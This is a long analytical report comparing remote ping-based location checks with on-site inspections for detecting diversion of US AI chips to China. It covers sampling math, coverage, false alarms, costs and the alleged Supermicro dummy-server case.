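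A tracker has its own battery and transmitter, so it works in the weeks when the chip can't respond to a ping. It can also show investigators the route and the warehouses along it, which a ping from the final data center cannot. But it moves with the packaging, so a smuggler who unpacks the servers can leave the tracker in Malaysia, where it will keep reporting the approved location. Now that the tactic is public, careful smugglers will look for trackers.

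The authorities also need a warrant or the company's consent to install a tracker, according to *Reason*, which cites *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision on GPS tracking. With a warrant, they can install one without the company's knowledge. This suits a criminal case that already has a suspect, but not routine checks on buyers whom nobody suspects. Installing a tracker requires access to the crate, which is harder to get when a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States.

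### Reporting transactions within a month

Another proposal, from a 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, would have companies notify BIS when a restricted AI chip changes owner or location and a foreign company or place is involved. BIS would keep the reports in a database and use them to look for diversion. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*, Grunewald and Fist's preferred version would apply to more than 100 items in category 4A090, with reports due within a month of the start of the transaction.

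This reporting deadline is the closest precedent for the one-month limit, but it would not require anyone to verify where the chips were by then. A report can cover crates in transit because it does not depend on the chips having power or a network connection, or on anyone's consent to enter a building. BIS would also learn from it that a company with no history was about to receive several hundred servers, perhaps early enough to visit before the company disappeared. But if exporters filed on the last day, BIS would learn where to look just as the month ended.

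Category 4A090 covers computers and assemblies, so each eight-GPU server may count as one item. If so, the threshold would let a company transfer 100 servers, containing 800 GPUs in total, without telling BIS. The 2,400-chip order that Epoch AI lists among the alleged diversions would exceed the threshold, at 300 servers. The 50 shipments that Kondi found in trade records almost certainly would not, because they averaged less than $300,000 each. Smugglers could also split a large order into smaller ones unless BIS added up the transfers to each buyer.

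A report is reliable only if the company filing it is honest, and a shell company would give an address that looks legitimate. Sellers can partly check a buyer's honesty before shipment. Avellar recommends software that searches corporate filings for hidden links between a buyer and restricted companies, but treats it as a pre-export check that can't monitor anything afterwards.

Even a false report has some use, because it commits the buyer to a place that an inspector can visit while the chips should still be in their crates. An honest report gives the later remote check an approved location to compare against. *Location Verification for AI Chips* includes a similar duty to report resales and retired chips, so the record stays current while a chip is offline.

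## How many chips each method reaches

A record of where every chip should be helps only if someone checks enough of the entries. CSET expects ping-based checks to be the better way to do this in the long term, because they scale better than inspections as companies deploy more chips. The comparison depends on whether one counts the sites checked or the chips checked.

Site coverage is the share of shipments or data centers that a method checks, and chip coverage is the share of chips it checks at those sites. An inspector who visits one data center in a hundred and reads every serial number there has 1 percent site coverage and 100 percent chip coverage. A remote tool installed on half the servers in every data center would have 100 percent site coverage and 50 percent chip coverage. If all sites are the same size, multiplying the two figures gives the share of all chips checked, which is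 1 percent for the inspector and 50 percent for the tool. However, the inspector can find out that chips are missing without reading every serial number.

### What a sample can find

Suppose a data center should hold 10,000 chips and 500 of them, or 5 percent, are missing. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

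| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | about 60 |
| 100 | 45% | about 300 |
| 10 | 6% | about 2,600 |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample hardly depends on the size of the site. A sample of 60 would work almost as well in a data center with 100,000 chips, as long as 5 percent of them were missing. A small sample would probably catch a large theft but could easily miss a small one, which suits an agency that mainly wants to disrupt large smuggling rings.

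The inspector has to draw the sample from the seller's list of shipped chips, because a sample drawn from the racks can't include missing chips. The sampled chips must also come from different servers. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so checking all 64 GPUs in eight servers amounts to checking one GPU in each, and the chance of detecting missing chips falls to about a third.

Inspections are weak on site coverage. If BIS visits 1 percent of shipments at random and a smuggler diverts ten shipments, the chance that BIS visits at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. To have an even chance of visiting at least one, BIS would have to visit nearly 7 percent of all shipments, and for a 95 percent chance, about 26 percent. The audited inspection rate for China and Hong Kong, under 1 percent, covers all goods, not just AI chips.

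Choosing shipments at random also favors a smuggler who sends a few large ones. If each shipment has a 1 percent chance of a visit, a smuggler who sends 10,000 chips in one shipment faces only that chance, but splitting them into ten shipments raises the chance of at least one visit to about 10 percent. BIS could correct this by making each shipment's chance of a visit proportional to the number of chips in it.

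A few inspections can cover many chips if the data centers are large, because the work grows with the number of sites rather than the number of chips. Ten visits to sites with 10,000 chips each would cover 100,000 chips, about as many as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does now, and inspectors would have to read only 600 serial numbers. They would still miss small shortfalls, however, and the software can repeat its check every day. CSET's point about scale is therefore weaker if new chips go into a few very large sites than if they go to many new ones.

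### Choosing by risk

Random visits are inefficient when inspectors have good leads. Suppose smugglers divert 20 of 1,000 shipments a year and BIS can visit ten. If it chooses them at random, it will reach a diverted shipment about once in five years. If it instead uses tips and trade records to identify 50 suspicious shipments, including ten of the 20 diverted ones, ten visits chosen at random from those 50 will find two diverted shipments a year on average, ten times as many.

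The gain depends on how accurate the leads are. If only one of the 50 suspicious shipments had been diverted, using the list would be no better than picking shipments at random. BIS's leads are probably better than that, judging by how many of its checks related to Russia and Belarus ended without a favorable rating.

Even with good leads, BIS would never visit the other ten diverted shipments in the example or learn that they existed. It could reserve two of its ten visits for shipments chosen at random from the 950 that nobody suspects. It would then lose a fifth of the diverted shipments it would otherwise find, and the random visits would reach a diverted shipment only about once in 50 years. Remote checks are better suited to covering unsuspected shipments because checking one more enrolled chip takes almost no work.

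Leads from past cases also point to the kinds of smuggler who got caught, and Epoch AI thinks most smugglers probably were not caught. The November 2026 remote access rule illustrates the problem. Martin reports that it requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. That list fits the Megaspeed case and the usual route through Malaysia, but it omits Vietnam and India, although known shipments have gone through both. Smugglers can also read the list and avoid the countries on it.

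Targeting a whole country also burdens many honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced additional compliance requirements. He worried about "vilifying an entire region".

### Which chips can reply

Fleet Intelligence doesn't require a signed reply from every chip, but it still leaves out some controlled chips.

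| Chips | Works with Fleet Intelligence | Service can verify the GPU's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | yes | yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell | yes | yes |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H20) | yes | no |
| Nvidia A100 | no | no |
| AMD, Google and Amazon chips | no | no |

The A100, which came before Hopper, is a small gap in coverage. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of AI hardware, counted 460,904 Hopper chips in the clusters it tracks and only 41,208 A100s. The A100 is also much slower, so smugglers have less reason to smuggle it.

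Hopper chips, which the survey calls "the installed base", are the larger problem. They include the about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Hopper chips can join the service, but the service can't yet verify which chip is replying. If Nvidia fixed that with an update, the owner would have to install it, and someone running smuggled chips has a strong incentive to keep the old firmware.

Other makers would need their own tools. AMD's chips fall under the same controls, but an AMD customer can't enroll in Nvidia's service, and all the tests on real chips described earlier used Nvidia GPUs. The underlying technology isn't unique to Nvidia. Google can already verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centers, according to CNAS (2024), but a system built to protect a company's own machines doesn't give BIS the location of a foreign buyer's chips. If only Nvidia's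 chips had to reply to location checks, smugglers could switch to another maker's, although they would have to find Chinese customers willing to adapt their software.

### Chips and buyers that remote checks leave out

Many chips left the United States or Taiwan before anybody required a location check. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it, applies to any controlled chip "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". The rule would cover a chip already in a Malaysian data center if its owner sold it to another company, even one in the same city. If the owner kept the chip, the text would not clearly require anything. No new requirement can reach the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China, because their holders will not comply voluntarily.

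Isolated data centers are a smaller group, and nobody has published a count of the chips in them. An inspector could install a sealed landmark inside the building, but somebody would have to return to collect its records and check that nobody had moved it, so on-site audits are simpler. If a regulator exempted isolated data centers from remote checks without visiting them, a smuggler could claim to run one.

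Nvidia's own requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States. It leaves out the five largest American cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, some of it in data centers abroad. This omission isn't very worrying, because these companies have a great deal to lose from a smuggling case and little to gain. The requirement also appears to leave out universities, distributors and pass-through companies, which is more worrying because they feature in the known cases.

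### 100,000 GPUs out of how many?

Nvidia gives the number of GPUs in Fleet Intelligence but not their share of its exports. Estimating that share is difficult mainly because most figures for the world's stock of AI chips measure computing power instead of the number of chips.

By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents and were running about 16 million, according to Epoch AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* puts the American share of AI supercomputing capacity at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. If all running AI chips are distributed the same way, about 4 million H100-equivalents were outside the United States, 2.4 million of them in China and 1.6 million elsewhere. The figure for China is reasonably close to the roughly 2 million implied by Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supply a third of the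 country's computing power.

Computing power can be converted into a number of chips using the ratio from Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, in which 466,000 chips equal 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.4 H100-equivalents per chip.

| Where the chips are | Chips running at the end of 2025 | Share that 100,000 GPUs would be | Share if the stock doubled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | about 2.9 million | 3.5% | about 2% |
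| Outside the United States and China | about 1.1 million | 9% | about 4% |

The last column is probably more accurate, because Nvidia's count dates from November 2026 and the stock has been growing fast, tripling in 2025. Some of the 100,000 GPUs are probably in the United States, which would also make the shares too high. Nvidia gave no breakdown by country, but its introduction to the service names Lambda, an American cloud company, as an early customer. However, the stock includes chips from other makers, so the service covers a somewhat larger share of Nvidia's chips than of all chips.

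Fleet Intelligence probably covers a few percent of the AI chips outside the United States and China, with a plausible range of 1 to 9 percent. Customs data could narrow this range. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database, updated in November 2026, that uses customs data to estimate which countries the chips are in.

Remote checks also could not have reached the 4 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought but were not running, even if every owner had cooperated. When a stock of chips triples in a year, a gap of that size corresponds to a delay of about two and a half months between a chip's sale and its first use. Part of that delay comes before the finished server ships to its buyer, and some of the idle chips may be broken or retired. Even so, the delay suggests that many honest buyers' chips would not respond to a remote check within a month of shipment because they would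 not be running yet.

### Who signs up

The enrolled chips are almost certainly not a random sample of the total, so coverage of a few percent is less useful than it might otherwise be. Companies enroll because they want something from Nvidia or the US government. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly wanted official partner status, which is valuable to a company that expects to be in business for years. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs. A shell company with one batch of servers to move has no use for partner status and will close before it would apply for approval again.

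A voluntary tool can therefore cover many chips but very few of the diverted ones. A mandate with penalties would get more reluctant buyers to use the tool, but the most determined smugglers would still prevent their chips from reporting a location.

High coverage of honest buyers can still help find the dishonest ones. In the earlier invented case, smugglers have diverted 2,000 of 100,000 exported chips. Suppose voluntary enrollment covers 5 percent of the honest owners' chips and none of the diverted ones. Of the 95,100 chips left outside the system, 2.1 percent are diverted, barely more than the original 2 percent. Enrollment this low gives inspectors almost no help in deciding which owners to visit.

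Suppose a mandate then enrolls 90 percent of the honest owners' chips and 10 percent of the diverted ones. That leaves 11,600 chips unenrolled, and 1,800 of them, or nearly 16 percent, are diverted. An inspector who picks an unenrolled chip at random is almost eight times as likely to pick a diverted one as before anyone enrolled.

Finding the chips that remote checks don't reach is possible only if BIS or the sellers have a complete list of exported chips, since otherwise nobody knows which ones are outside the system. It also requires an inspector, and if remote checks fully replaced on-site inspections, nobody would look for the missing chips, even though the checks would have narrowed the search from 100,000 chips to 11,600.

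## How far each result can be trusted

An inspector who finds one of those 11,600 chips can still reach the wrong conclusion, and a prompt reply to a landmark server can also be misleading. The reliability premise is that remote location checks are wrong no more often than on-site inspections. Nobody has published an error rate for either method when owners cheat, so the comparison has to start with what each method can show and how an owner could defeat it.

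### Four facts about a chip

A regulator may need to establish a chip's identity, its location, who holds it and who uses it. Avellar divides verification along similar lines, into checks on a chip's location, on the companies that acquire or access it, and on what they do with it. The chip's identity needs checking too, because a server found in the right warehouse may not be the one the seller shipped.

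| Fact | Ping with a signed reply | Visit that reads labels | Visit that tests machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chip it is | yes, unless someone has copied the key | no, only what the label states | yes |
| Where it is | somewhere within a circle | only where the labels are | the exact building, on that day |
| Who holds it | no | partly, from leases and invoices | partly, from leases and invoices |
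| Who uses it | no | partly, from customer contracts | partly, from contracts and running workloads |

On-site inspections vary in thoroughness more than people usually acknowledge. An officer who photographs stickers in a warehouse learns much less than one who has a server opened and switched on, but each visit counts as one post-shipment verification.

Supporters of pings present the blank in the last row as a safeguard. The Center for AI Safety notes that the software would only confirm a chip's rough region, without revealing which models the chip trains or what data it processes. That should reassure honest customers, but a regulator who wants to know who is using a chip needs other evidence.

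### Three test cases

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia legally buys a GPU, keeps it in the approved data center and rents it to a firm in Shenzhen. The chip passes a location check because it has not moved, even though the rental may breach the new remote access rule. An inspector could ask for the customer list, but if the list showed only a company registered in Singapore, someone would have to search corporate records for the owner.

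Suppose the cloud company breaks its license terms by selling the server to a trader 10 km away in the same city. Moving the server would change the round-trip time by about 0.1 ms, which is well within the normal variation in network delay. The chip's internet address might also change, but that can happen when a company switches providers for ordinary reasons. An inspector at the approved address would find the server missing. If the trader instead left the server where it was, the inspector would find it there and could learn of the sale only from documents or staff.

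Sellers sometimes learn more by checking the end user before anything ships. In a smuggling case involving Thailand, the Justice Department alleges that a buyer named English placed an order in October 2023 that included 600 servers with controlled chips. The chipmaker reviewed the order in early February 2024 and could not verify the end user, and English never completed the purchase. That April, English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed a certificate naming it as the end user, but this deal also failed. The certificate required only a signature, so it did not test whether there was a real buyer behind the order, as the chipmaker's inquiries did.

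A chip in storage produces the opposite result from a rented one. It can't reply to a ping, so a remote check establishes none of the four facts. An inspector can see the building and read the lease, which usually shows who holds the crate. The chip has no power, so nobody is using it. But the inspector will find it hard to confirm which chip is inside, because a sealed crate shows only a label.

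### CSET's criteria and ratings

CSET's September 2026 report rates location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, these mean that someone other than the owner can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to use, the method works even if the owner tries to cheat, and the regulator can repeat the check. Feldgoise, one of the report's three researchers, told Tavenner how five kinds of method rated.

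| Kind of method | Source of the evidence | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | a visitor at the site | yes |
| Mail-in inspection | items the owner sends | no |
| Video inspection | a camera at the owner's site | no |
| Inventory management tools | records of equipment | no |
| Geolocation by ping | timed replies to trusted servers | yes |
| Geolocation by GPS | satellite signals | no |
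| Geolocation by network topology | the networks a chip connects to | no |

The last three rows are all types of geolocation. Every method that failed fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. All of these failed methods are weak because the owner supplies or can alter the evidence. For example, a company that has sold a server can leave it listed in the inventory.

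CSET qualifies its own recommendation by warning that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that limit its value and have had too little attention. Voltgrid News, relaying another outlet's account of the report, lists three shortcomings of pings: they can't distinguish neighboring sites, they can't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

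The third shortcoming is consistent with a pass on security only if "secure" means hard to defeat rather than impossible to defeat. Feldgoise's account of the benefits supports that reading, since he argues that location checks would help partly by forcing smugglers to spend money on getting around them, though he says it is unknowable how much smuggling this would deter. Being hard to defeat is a reasonable standard for a system that generates leads for inspectors, but a low one for a system used without visits.

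### Missed diversions

A remote check misses a diversion when it accepts a reply for a chip that is in the wrong place or held by the wrong party. The same-city resale causes such a miss without any technical deception. An attacker can cause other misses by falsifying one of three things.

| What the attacker falsifies | Effect | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's identity | another machine answers in the chip's name | a key that nobody can copy |
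| The apparent distance | a distant chip seems to be nearby | converting time to distance at the speed of light |
| The report | the regulator receives a result that no honest measurement produced | signed replies and several independent landmarks |

Copying a chip's key would do the most damage, because another device could use the copy next to a landmark and pass even the strictest timing test. GeoComply treats extracting the key as impossible, but it sells location technology and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Tee and Happel doubt that the key is safe, and their view is more credible here because a smuggler has the chip for as long as extraction takes.

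How much the weakness matters depends on the time and money needed to extract a key from each chip. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler with 2,000 chips must extract 2,000 keys. That would be a strong deterrent if each extraction took weeks in a laboratory, but almost none if someone found a flaw that worked on every chip of a model. Even an expensive extraction could pay for itself, because each H200 in a server was worth about 750,000 yuan at October 2026 asking prices in mainland China.

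Falsified distances are easier for a regulator to prevent, but every step that reduces missed diversions in this way also increases false alarms. For example, applying the strict speed-of-light limit stops owners from using private cables to falsify distances, but it also produces larger circles, which fail to rule out China for more honest owners.

False reports are the most practical threat to Nvidia's current service, at least for Hopper chips, because an attacker needs only control of the server, not a laboratory.

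### False alarms

Most false alarms should come from slow networks, and repeating the measurement prevents some of them. If heavy traffic delays half of all pings, and the delays are independent, the chance that 20 pings are all slow is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and the fastest reply will be close to the true minimum. But 20 pings sent within a tenth of a second all meet the same traffic, so their delays aren't independent, and the landmark has to spread them over hours instead.

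A long route is harder to deal with because it delays every ping. In a hypothetical example, an internet provider in Kuala Lumpur routes its Singapore traffic through Hong Kong. The signal travels about 5,100 km each way instead of about 300 km, so the round trip takes at least 51 ms. A ping from a landmark in Singapore can then only show that the chip is within 5,100 km, an area that includes most of China. Daily pings would give the same result until the provider changed the route or somebody installed a closer landmark.

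False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is low, because most chips are where they should be. Suppose 60,000 chips reply, 300 of them have been diverted, and the check flags 80 percent of the diverted chips and 2 percent of the others. It would then flag 240 diverted chips and 1,194 that were not diverted.

| | Diverted chips flagged | Other chips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
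|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 240 | 1,194 | 17% |
| After repeat checks that clear 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 228 | 119 | 66% |

The first measurement produces 1,434 flags, nearly the number of end-use checks BIS carries out in a year. Repeat checks reduce these to 347 and wrongly clear only 12 diverted chips. Without the repeat checks, a regulator who treated every flag as a diversion would be wrong five times out of six.

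Checking the flags takes less work than their number suggests. A slow network route affects every chip in a building, so the 1,194 false alarms might come from two or three data centers, and one conversation with an internet provider could clear hundreds. Diverted chips also cluster, since smugglers move whole servers. Investigators should therefore group flags by site before deciding where to go. They should also record an alarm as "not confirmed" until they have looked into it, because a wrong entry on a government list can cut off an honest company's supplies.

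Inspectors raise false alarms too. They can conclude that a company is absent when it has only moved its office, or that a clerk is being evasive when he just can't find a delivery note. BIS can rate such cases "unverified", and a remote system would need an equivalent rating.

### Silent chips

Treating a silent chip as diverted risks a false alarm, and ignoring the silence risks missing a diversion. The better choice depends on how common silence is among honest owners, which changes with time. Suppose again that smugglers have diverted 2,000 of 100,000 exported chips, and that 95 percent of the diverted chips stay silent throughout. Many honest owners are still installing their chips after a month, but few are after six, so silence is stronger evidence of diversion at six months than at one.

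| Time since shipment | Honest chips silent | Diverted chips silent | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39,200 (40%) | 1,900 | 4.6% |
| 3 months | 14,700 (15%) | 1,900 | 11% |
| 6 months | 4,900 (5%) | 1,900 | 28% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern would hold for any realistic set. Silence is least informative at one month, when the limit requires an answer. It roughly doubles the probability that a chip has been diverted, but more than 95 percent of silent chips have not been. By six months, silence is a good reason for a visit, though a shell company may be gone by then.

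A regulator can better interpret a chip's failure to respond to location checks by considering what else it knows about the buyer. If a bank said before the sale that it would keep its servers offline, the lack of response is expected, and a single inspection can confirm the explanation. A new company that claimed to have a finished data center should have to explain why none of its chips have responded for a month.

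For a chip that gives a quick, signed reply far from any restricted border, a remote check is probably at least as reliable as a visit in showing that the chip is not in China. It is more reliable than a visit in which the officer only reads labels. But the reliability premise applies to every chip, including those that don't reply, and a remote check gives no result for those. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, so there is nothing to verify when an owner makes no claim.

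### How owners deceive inspectors

Advance notice makes most other deceptions possible. Owners can use it to move goods out, as Rehman warns, or to bring them in. A company that has sold its servers could borrow similar ones for a day, and two dishonest companies could share a set if inspectors visited them in different weeks. Inspectors can make this harder by visiting related sites on the same day and by recording the GPUs' own serial numbers, so they can tell if they are shown the same machine twice.

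A sticker is far easier to move than a server, and an officer who matches stickers with an invoice is comparing two things that the owner may have prepared. This is a reasonable way to catch careless record-keeping, but to catch a smuggler, the officer has to test something that is hard to imitate, such as a working GPU.

An owner can also steer the visit by choosing which room to open and which crates to unpack. The sample is then not random, so the calculations about random samples no longer apply. Checking sixty serial numbers can expose a 5 percent shortfall if the inspector chooses them, but would expose nothing if the owner does.

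A bribed inspector can certify an empty room, and the risk is real because one diverted order can be worth hundreds of times an inspector's salary. The usual precautions are to send two people, rotate them, and have someone at headquarters choose the serial numbers and study the photographs. BIS can't assume the photographs will be studied, because its supervisors sometimes rated checks without seeing any. Remote checks are also vulnerable to bribery, through the staff who run the landmarks and edit the list of approved locations. One corrupt employee there could clear thousands of chips.

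### The Supermicro case

The best-documented attempt to deceive inspectors is the case over Supermicro's servers, though most of what follows is still allegation. According to the Justice Department's announcement of the March 2026 indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, three men directed a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for itself. The men were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Workers in the United States assembled many of the servers, which then went through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

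*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that at least $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers that Company-1 bought went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, and that the servers held B200, H100 and H200 GPUs.

Prosecutors describe two inspections. Supermicro's own compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025. The defendants allegedly prepared by setting out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro machines, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones, which had already gone to China. They allegedly reused some of the dummies in December 2025, when the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification. Before the inspectors came, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker allegedly moving labels and serial number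 stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, then packing the replicas in Supermicro's packaging.

The Commerce inspectors were meant to see boxed servers with the right labels in a rented warehouse. Neither the announcement nor the summary gives the number of servers on display. The Justice Department calls the staging an "attempt to pass" the inspection but does not say whether it worked, so the case doesn't prove that Commerce's officers were fooled. The case is stronger evidence against the August audit, because the sales network could still try the same trick four months later.

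The problems inside Supermicro began before either inspection. According to the summary, the compliance team noticed that Company-1's purchases were growing, put holds on shipments and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, controlling what auditors could see, and helping to produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data center space. The announcement includes no allegation of bribery, and the auditor could have been friendly without being paid. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors regard Liaw as the mastermind. If they are right, one of the people with the most power to enforce the company's rules was working against them.

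The evidence has become stronger since March. Sun pleaded guilty in an agreement with prosecutors, while Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (October 2026). Sun is one of the two men accused of relabeling the dummies, so his plea supports that part of the story, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The company is not a defendant, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states, and its chief executive says the men deceived it too.

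On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds a defendant, Shuwei Shao. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the diversion was partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The allegation connects the two largest known cases, and if some of the same servers appear in both, Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions may count them twice.

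### What a remote check would have shown

If BIS had been running a remote location check with a one-month deadline in 2025, none of the servers that went to China in April and May would have given a valid reply from Southeast Asia by mid-June. At an assumed price of $400,000 for an eight-GPU server, $510 million buys about 1,275 servers, or 10,200 GPUs. BIS would have known that roughly 10,000 of a single buyer's GPUs had not given a valid reply, about two months before Supermicro's audit and six months before the Commerce inspection.

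If all the chips had failed to respond at once, that would have been a valuable lead but not proof, because chips in an unfinished data center would also fail to respond. Company-1 was ready to explain that the servers were in storage, and it had leases for the space. If remote checks had fully replaced visits, BIS would have had to accept this explanation or punish the company without an inspection. Under a remote-first system, BIS would have sent an inspector, who might have been shown the same warehouse of dummy servers at an earlier date.

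The defendants could have tried to make the system report that the chips were in Southeast Asia, but that would have taken much more skill than moving stickers, at least for the B200s, whose identity Nvidia's service can verify. The remote check has a clear advantage here because a replica that can fool an officer who reads its label can't sign a cryptographic challenge.

Who would have received the alert also matters. Supermicro's compliance team raised concerns, but insiders allegedly overrode them. If the report that 10,000 GPUs were not responding had gone only to the seller, the same insiders could have explained it away. The single reporting body that CSET recommends would help only if it were outside the sales chain.

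Inspectors could use the remote check's challenge-and-signature test on site. An officer in the warehouse could pick a server at random, have someone switch it on with every network cable unplugged, and give it a fresh challenge from a laptop. A valid signature would show that the GPU is genuine and matches the seller's records. The officer would not need to time the reply, because a disconnected machine can't forward the challenge to China. The same test would work in a data center that never goes online. Chip makers would have to provide suitable software, and the officer would have to bring a trusted copy.

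Power and cooling would limit the number of tests, since a large AI server draws far more power than an ordinary wall socket can supply and some models need liquid cooling. If every server in a warehouse were a replica, one test would be enough to detect the substitution. If half were replicas, five random tests would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If only a tenth were, the probability would be about 41 percent, and the officer would need 29 tests to reach 95 percent.

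## What each method costs, alone and combined

An officer who has to start up 29 servers in a rented warehouse will need at least a day and probably an electrician. Only reading the labels is quicker and cheaper, but dummy servers can defeat that kind of inspection. Whether a remote location check costs less per diverted chip found therefore depends on how thorough the on-site inspection is. It also depends on who investigates the remote check's alarms, because that work costs money too.

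### Who pays for what

| Cost | Arises with | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' pay and travel | BIS visits | US taxpayers |
| Inspectors' or auditors' pay and travel | visits by sellers or private auditors | the seller or exporter |
| Escorting inspectors, opening and restarting servers | all visits | the buyer |
| Firmware and reporting software | remote checks | the chip maker |
| Landmark servers and their calibration | remote checks | whoever runs the network |
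| Installing software, opening the firewall | remote checks | the chip's owner |
| Security testing | remote checks | the chip maker and the network operator |
| Looking into alarms | mainly remote checks | BIS, the seller and the flagged owner |

Sellers recover much of their share through prices, so honest buyers help pay for either method.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates a low federal cost for a remote system because companies would pay most of the total. Inspections by private auditors would also keep most of the cost out of the federal budget, so a low federal cost is no reason to prefer remote checks to inspections.

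BIS's staffing figures allow a rough estimate of what a visit costs. If 13 officers and agents had made all of the roughly 1,500 end-use checks a year in 2022 and 2023, each would have made about 115 a year. Assuming each person costs $500,000 a year, including travel, housing and office space abroad, a check costs about $4,350. This leaves out the cost of the specialists in the United States who choose the cases, and it includes pre-license checks, which may take less work than testing GPUs. For a thorough visit to an AI chip buyer, $10,000 is a reasonable estimate, though the true cost could easily be half or double that.

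Nearly all of the cost of on-site inspections recurs with each visit. Most of the spending on remote checks comes before the first ping, and each further ping costs almost nothing unless it raises an alarm.

### Landmark servers, in 2024 and later

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS report, estimated that a basic remote system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The estimate, now mainly of historical interest, assumed several dozen landmark servers at most. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to house and maintain, figures the report calls "extremely tentative". Over three years, 48 servers would cost between $360,000 and $1.08 million, so the servers alone could use up the whole budget and leave nothing for software engineers, security tests or people to investigate alarms.

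Later IAPS figures, reported by Transformer, are much higher. They are based on 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer also reports a figure of under $1 million, but it covers only the firmware update.

The gap comes partly from the number of landmark servers. The 2024 report uses few because it sets an easy task, showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. In its worked example, a landmark in Osaka gets a reply from a data center in Tokyo with a one-way time of 4.665 ms. At fiber speed, the chip is at most 933 km away, which rules out China, so Tokyo needs no landmark of its own. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same reply allows a distance of about 1,400 km, enough to reach northeastern China. A regulator worried about private cables would therefore have to add a landmark in Tokyo, and probably in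 many other cities. The report acknowledges that placing several landmarks in each city of interest would make cheating harder but probably raise costs significantly.

The price per server also rose, to between four and 12 times the 2024 figure. The higher price probably covers staff as well as rack space, because operators have to protect the servers against break-ins and hacking and recalibrate them as networks change. Calibration is laborious because delays can be out of proportion to distance. In the data behind the 2024 report, the average round trip took about 356 ms from Seoul to Shanghai and about 349 ms from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

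For data centers close to a restricted border, the later technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests adding authenticated satellite signals to the pings. The owner would have to pay to install an antenna. Consulting internet providers about suspicious readings also takes staff time on both sides.

Even the highest of these figures, $12.5 million a year, is small when spread over many chips. It would have come to about $11 per chip per year if all of the roughly 1.1 million AI chips running outside the United States and China at the end of 2025 had taken part. For a system with only 100,000 chips, the size of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the same network would cost $125 per chip per year. That is a quarter of one percent of the price of a GPU, which is about $50,000 at the assumed server price of $400,000.

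The landmark network needs only five hundred rented servers, which weakens the infrastructure part of Tech Policy Press's objection that useful tracking would need vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive verification. The objection is stronger on verification, because investigators have to work out who controls a cluster, and a larger landmark network does not reduce the cost of employing them.

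### The Georgetown cost model

Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and his colleagues at Georgetown University's CSET compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. For each scenario, they modeled the cost of physical inspections and of pings, and the number of diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET's report describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial".

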